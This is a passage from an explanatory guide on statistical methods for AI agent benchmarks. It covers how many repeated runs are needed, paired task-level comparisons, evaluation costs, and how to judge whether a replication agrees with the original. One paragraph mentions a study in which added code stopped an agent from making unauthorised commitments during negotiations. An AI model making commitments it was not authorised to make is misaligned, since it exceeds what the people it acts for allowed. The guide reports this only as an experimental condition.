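If σ is the run-to-run standard deviation, each agent needs

*n* ≥ 2[(*z*₁ + *z*₂)σ/Δ]²

runs. For σ = 1.5 and Δ = 2, this gives 2 × (2.8 × 0.75)² = 8.8, so nine runs per agent. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number for the lowest, median and highest standard deviations in their study:

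| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. A stricter significance level or higher power also requires more runs. To detect a 2-point difference when σ is 1.5, each agent needs 14 runs at the 1% significance level, or 15 runs for 95% power at the 5% level. The 1% level is sensible for a leaderboard with many agents, because dozens of comparisons at the 5% level will produce some false differences.

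The formula assumes that the evaluator already knows σ. If the evaluator has to estimate σ from the same runs, the 2-point comparison needs about ten runs per agent instead of nine. Where the table shows one run, one run is enough only if earlier work on the same benchmark gives a reliable σ. σ also doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks, so a significant result shows that one agent is better on these tasks, not necessarily on similar ones.

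### Comparing two agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, some of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks cancels out, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Comparing them this way requires the verdict for each agent on each task. Suppose agent A solves 220 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 200, so A leads by 4 percentage points. The table shows two ways this could happen.

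| | Mostly the same tasks | Mostly different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 190 | 120 |
| Only A solves | 30 | 100 |
| Only B solves | 10 | 80 |
| Neither solves | 270 | 200 |
| 95% interval for A's lead, in points | 1.5 to 6.5 | −1.2 to 9.2 |

If *b* is the number of tasks that only A solves and *c* the number that only B solves, the standard error of the difference is

√[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*]/*N*

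In the column where the agents solve mostly the same tasks, this is 1.3 points, and the evidence that A is better is strong. In the other column it is 2.7 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. Someone who has only the two totals can't tell these cases apart and has to treat the runs as unrelated, which gives an interval from about −2 to 10.

If each agent has several runs, the evaluator subtracts B's success rate from A's on each task. The standard error is then the standard deviation of these differences divided by √*N*.

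How much pairing narrows the interval depends on how similarly the agents behave. Liu compared Qwen3.5-9B's standard set-up with several changes to it on the same scenarios. One change, code that stops the agent from making unauthorised commitments, raised the success rate by 3 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 5.8. An unpaired comparison would have had a margin of about ±5 points, so pairing narrowed it by roughly a third.

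Another change added long instructions about protecting private information. The success rate fell by 7 points, with an interval from 2.7 to 12.3, about as wide as it would have been without pairing. These instructions changed the agent's behaviour much more than the previous change did, reducing the share of negotiations that ended in a deal from 59% to 26%, so the results with and without them had less in common.

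### Cost, more tasks and more repeats

The main objection to repeated runs is the compute and money they require. Bjarnason and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU hours for the two models they served themselves, or roughly 44 GPU hours per run. Comparing two such agents with nine runs each would take about 800 GPU hours. The problem is worse for large leaderboards. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000 with mostly single runs, so running everything nine times would cost around $360,000.

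Bjarnason and colleagues accept that this is a serious concern, especially for universities. They reply that decisions based on unreliable scores cost more in the long term, but they don't estimate how much more. A stronger reply is that most comparisons don't need nine runs. If one agent scores 64% and another 35%, a single run of each is enough to show which is better on that benchmark. The evaluator can repeat runs only for close results that affect a decision, and report the others with a margin of error calculated from one run.

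The evaluator can also estimate the variation without rerunning the full benchmark by repeating a random sample of the tasks, for example 100 tasks with three more attempts each. These repeats give an estimate of *W*, which the evaluator can use to calculate the likely run-to-run standard deviation for the full benchmark. The sample has to be random because repeating only the failed tasks would give a misleading value.

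For estimating general ability on a fixed budget, running more tasks is better than making more attempts at each. With 5,000 attempts, DeepSWE-preview's score would have a standard error of about 0.7 points if each attempt were at a different task, compared with 1.7 points if there were ten attempts at each of 500 tasks. This assumes that the new tasks are as varied as the old ones. Adding minor variations on existing tasks would reduce the error much less.

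More attempts at each task are better if the evaluator wants to measure consistency or find out why particular tasks fail. Measuring pass^5, for example, requires at least five attempts per task. More attempts may also be the only option, because a benchmark has a fixed number of tasks and writing good new ones can cost more than running the agent again.

### When a replication agrees with the original

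A common test of a replication is whether its score differs significantly from the original. But this test is easiest to pass when the evidence is poor, because very uncertain scores rarely differ significantly. A better rule uses a margin that the evaluators choose before they see the new score:

1. Choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter, such as 3 points.
2. Calculate the difference between the two average scores and its 95% interval. If both teams used the same tasks, the interval is the difference ± 1.96 × √(σ₁²/*n*₁ + σ₂²/*n*₂), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the run-to-run standard deviations and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs.
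3. If the whole interval is within 3 points of zero, the replication agrees with the original. If the whole interval is more than 3 points from zero, it disagrees. Otherwise the result is undecided, and the teams need more runs.

The table applies this rule with standard deviations of 1.5 points.

| Original | Replication | Runs by each team | 95% interval for the difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
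| 33% | 31% | 1 | −6.2 to 2.2 | Undecided |
| 33% | 31% | 6 | −3.7 to −0.3 | Undecided |
| 33% | 32% | 6 | −2.7 to 0.7 | Agrees |
| 33% | 27% | 6 | −7.7 to −4.3 | Disagrees |

If the true scores are equal, six runs by each team give about an 87% chance of showing agreement within 3 points. With a margin of 2 points, 12 runs by each team give about an 81% chance. Teams that estimate the standard deviation from a few runs should replace 1.96 with the larger value from the *t* distribution. With six runs each, this value is about 2.2, which doesn't change any of the results in the table.

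The replicating team can't make up for an original score that comes from a single run. Even if the team runs the agent 100 times, the original score's variation gives the difference between the two scores a margin of about ±3 points, so the team can hardly ever show agreement within 3 points. The original evaluator has to provide the repeats, which is a good reason to publish more than one run of an important result.

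If the teams used different samples of tasks, the interval also has to include the uncertainty from sampling tasks. If they used the same tasks and published the verdicts, they can compare results on each task to find changes that don't show up in the totals. Suppose the original agent solved a task in all ten attempts and the replication failed it in all ten. If nothing had changed, the probability of this would be below one in a million, whatever the agent's true chance of solving the task. The likely cause is a difference in the set-up, such as a missing package in the sandbox, and it needs fixing even if the overall scores agree.
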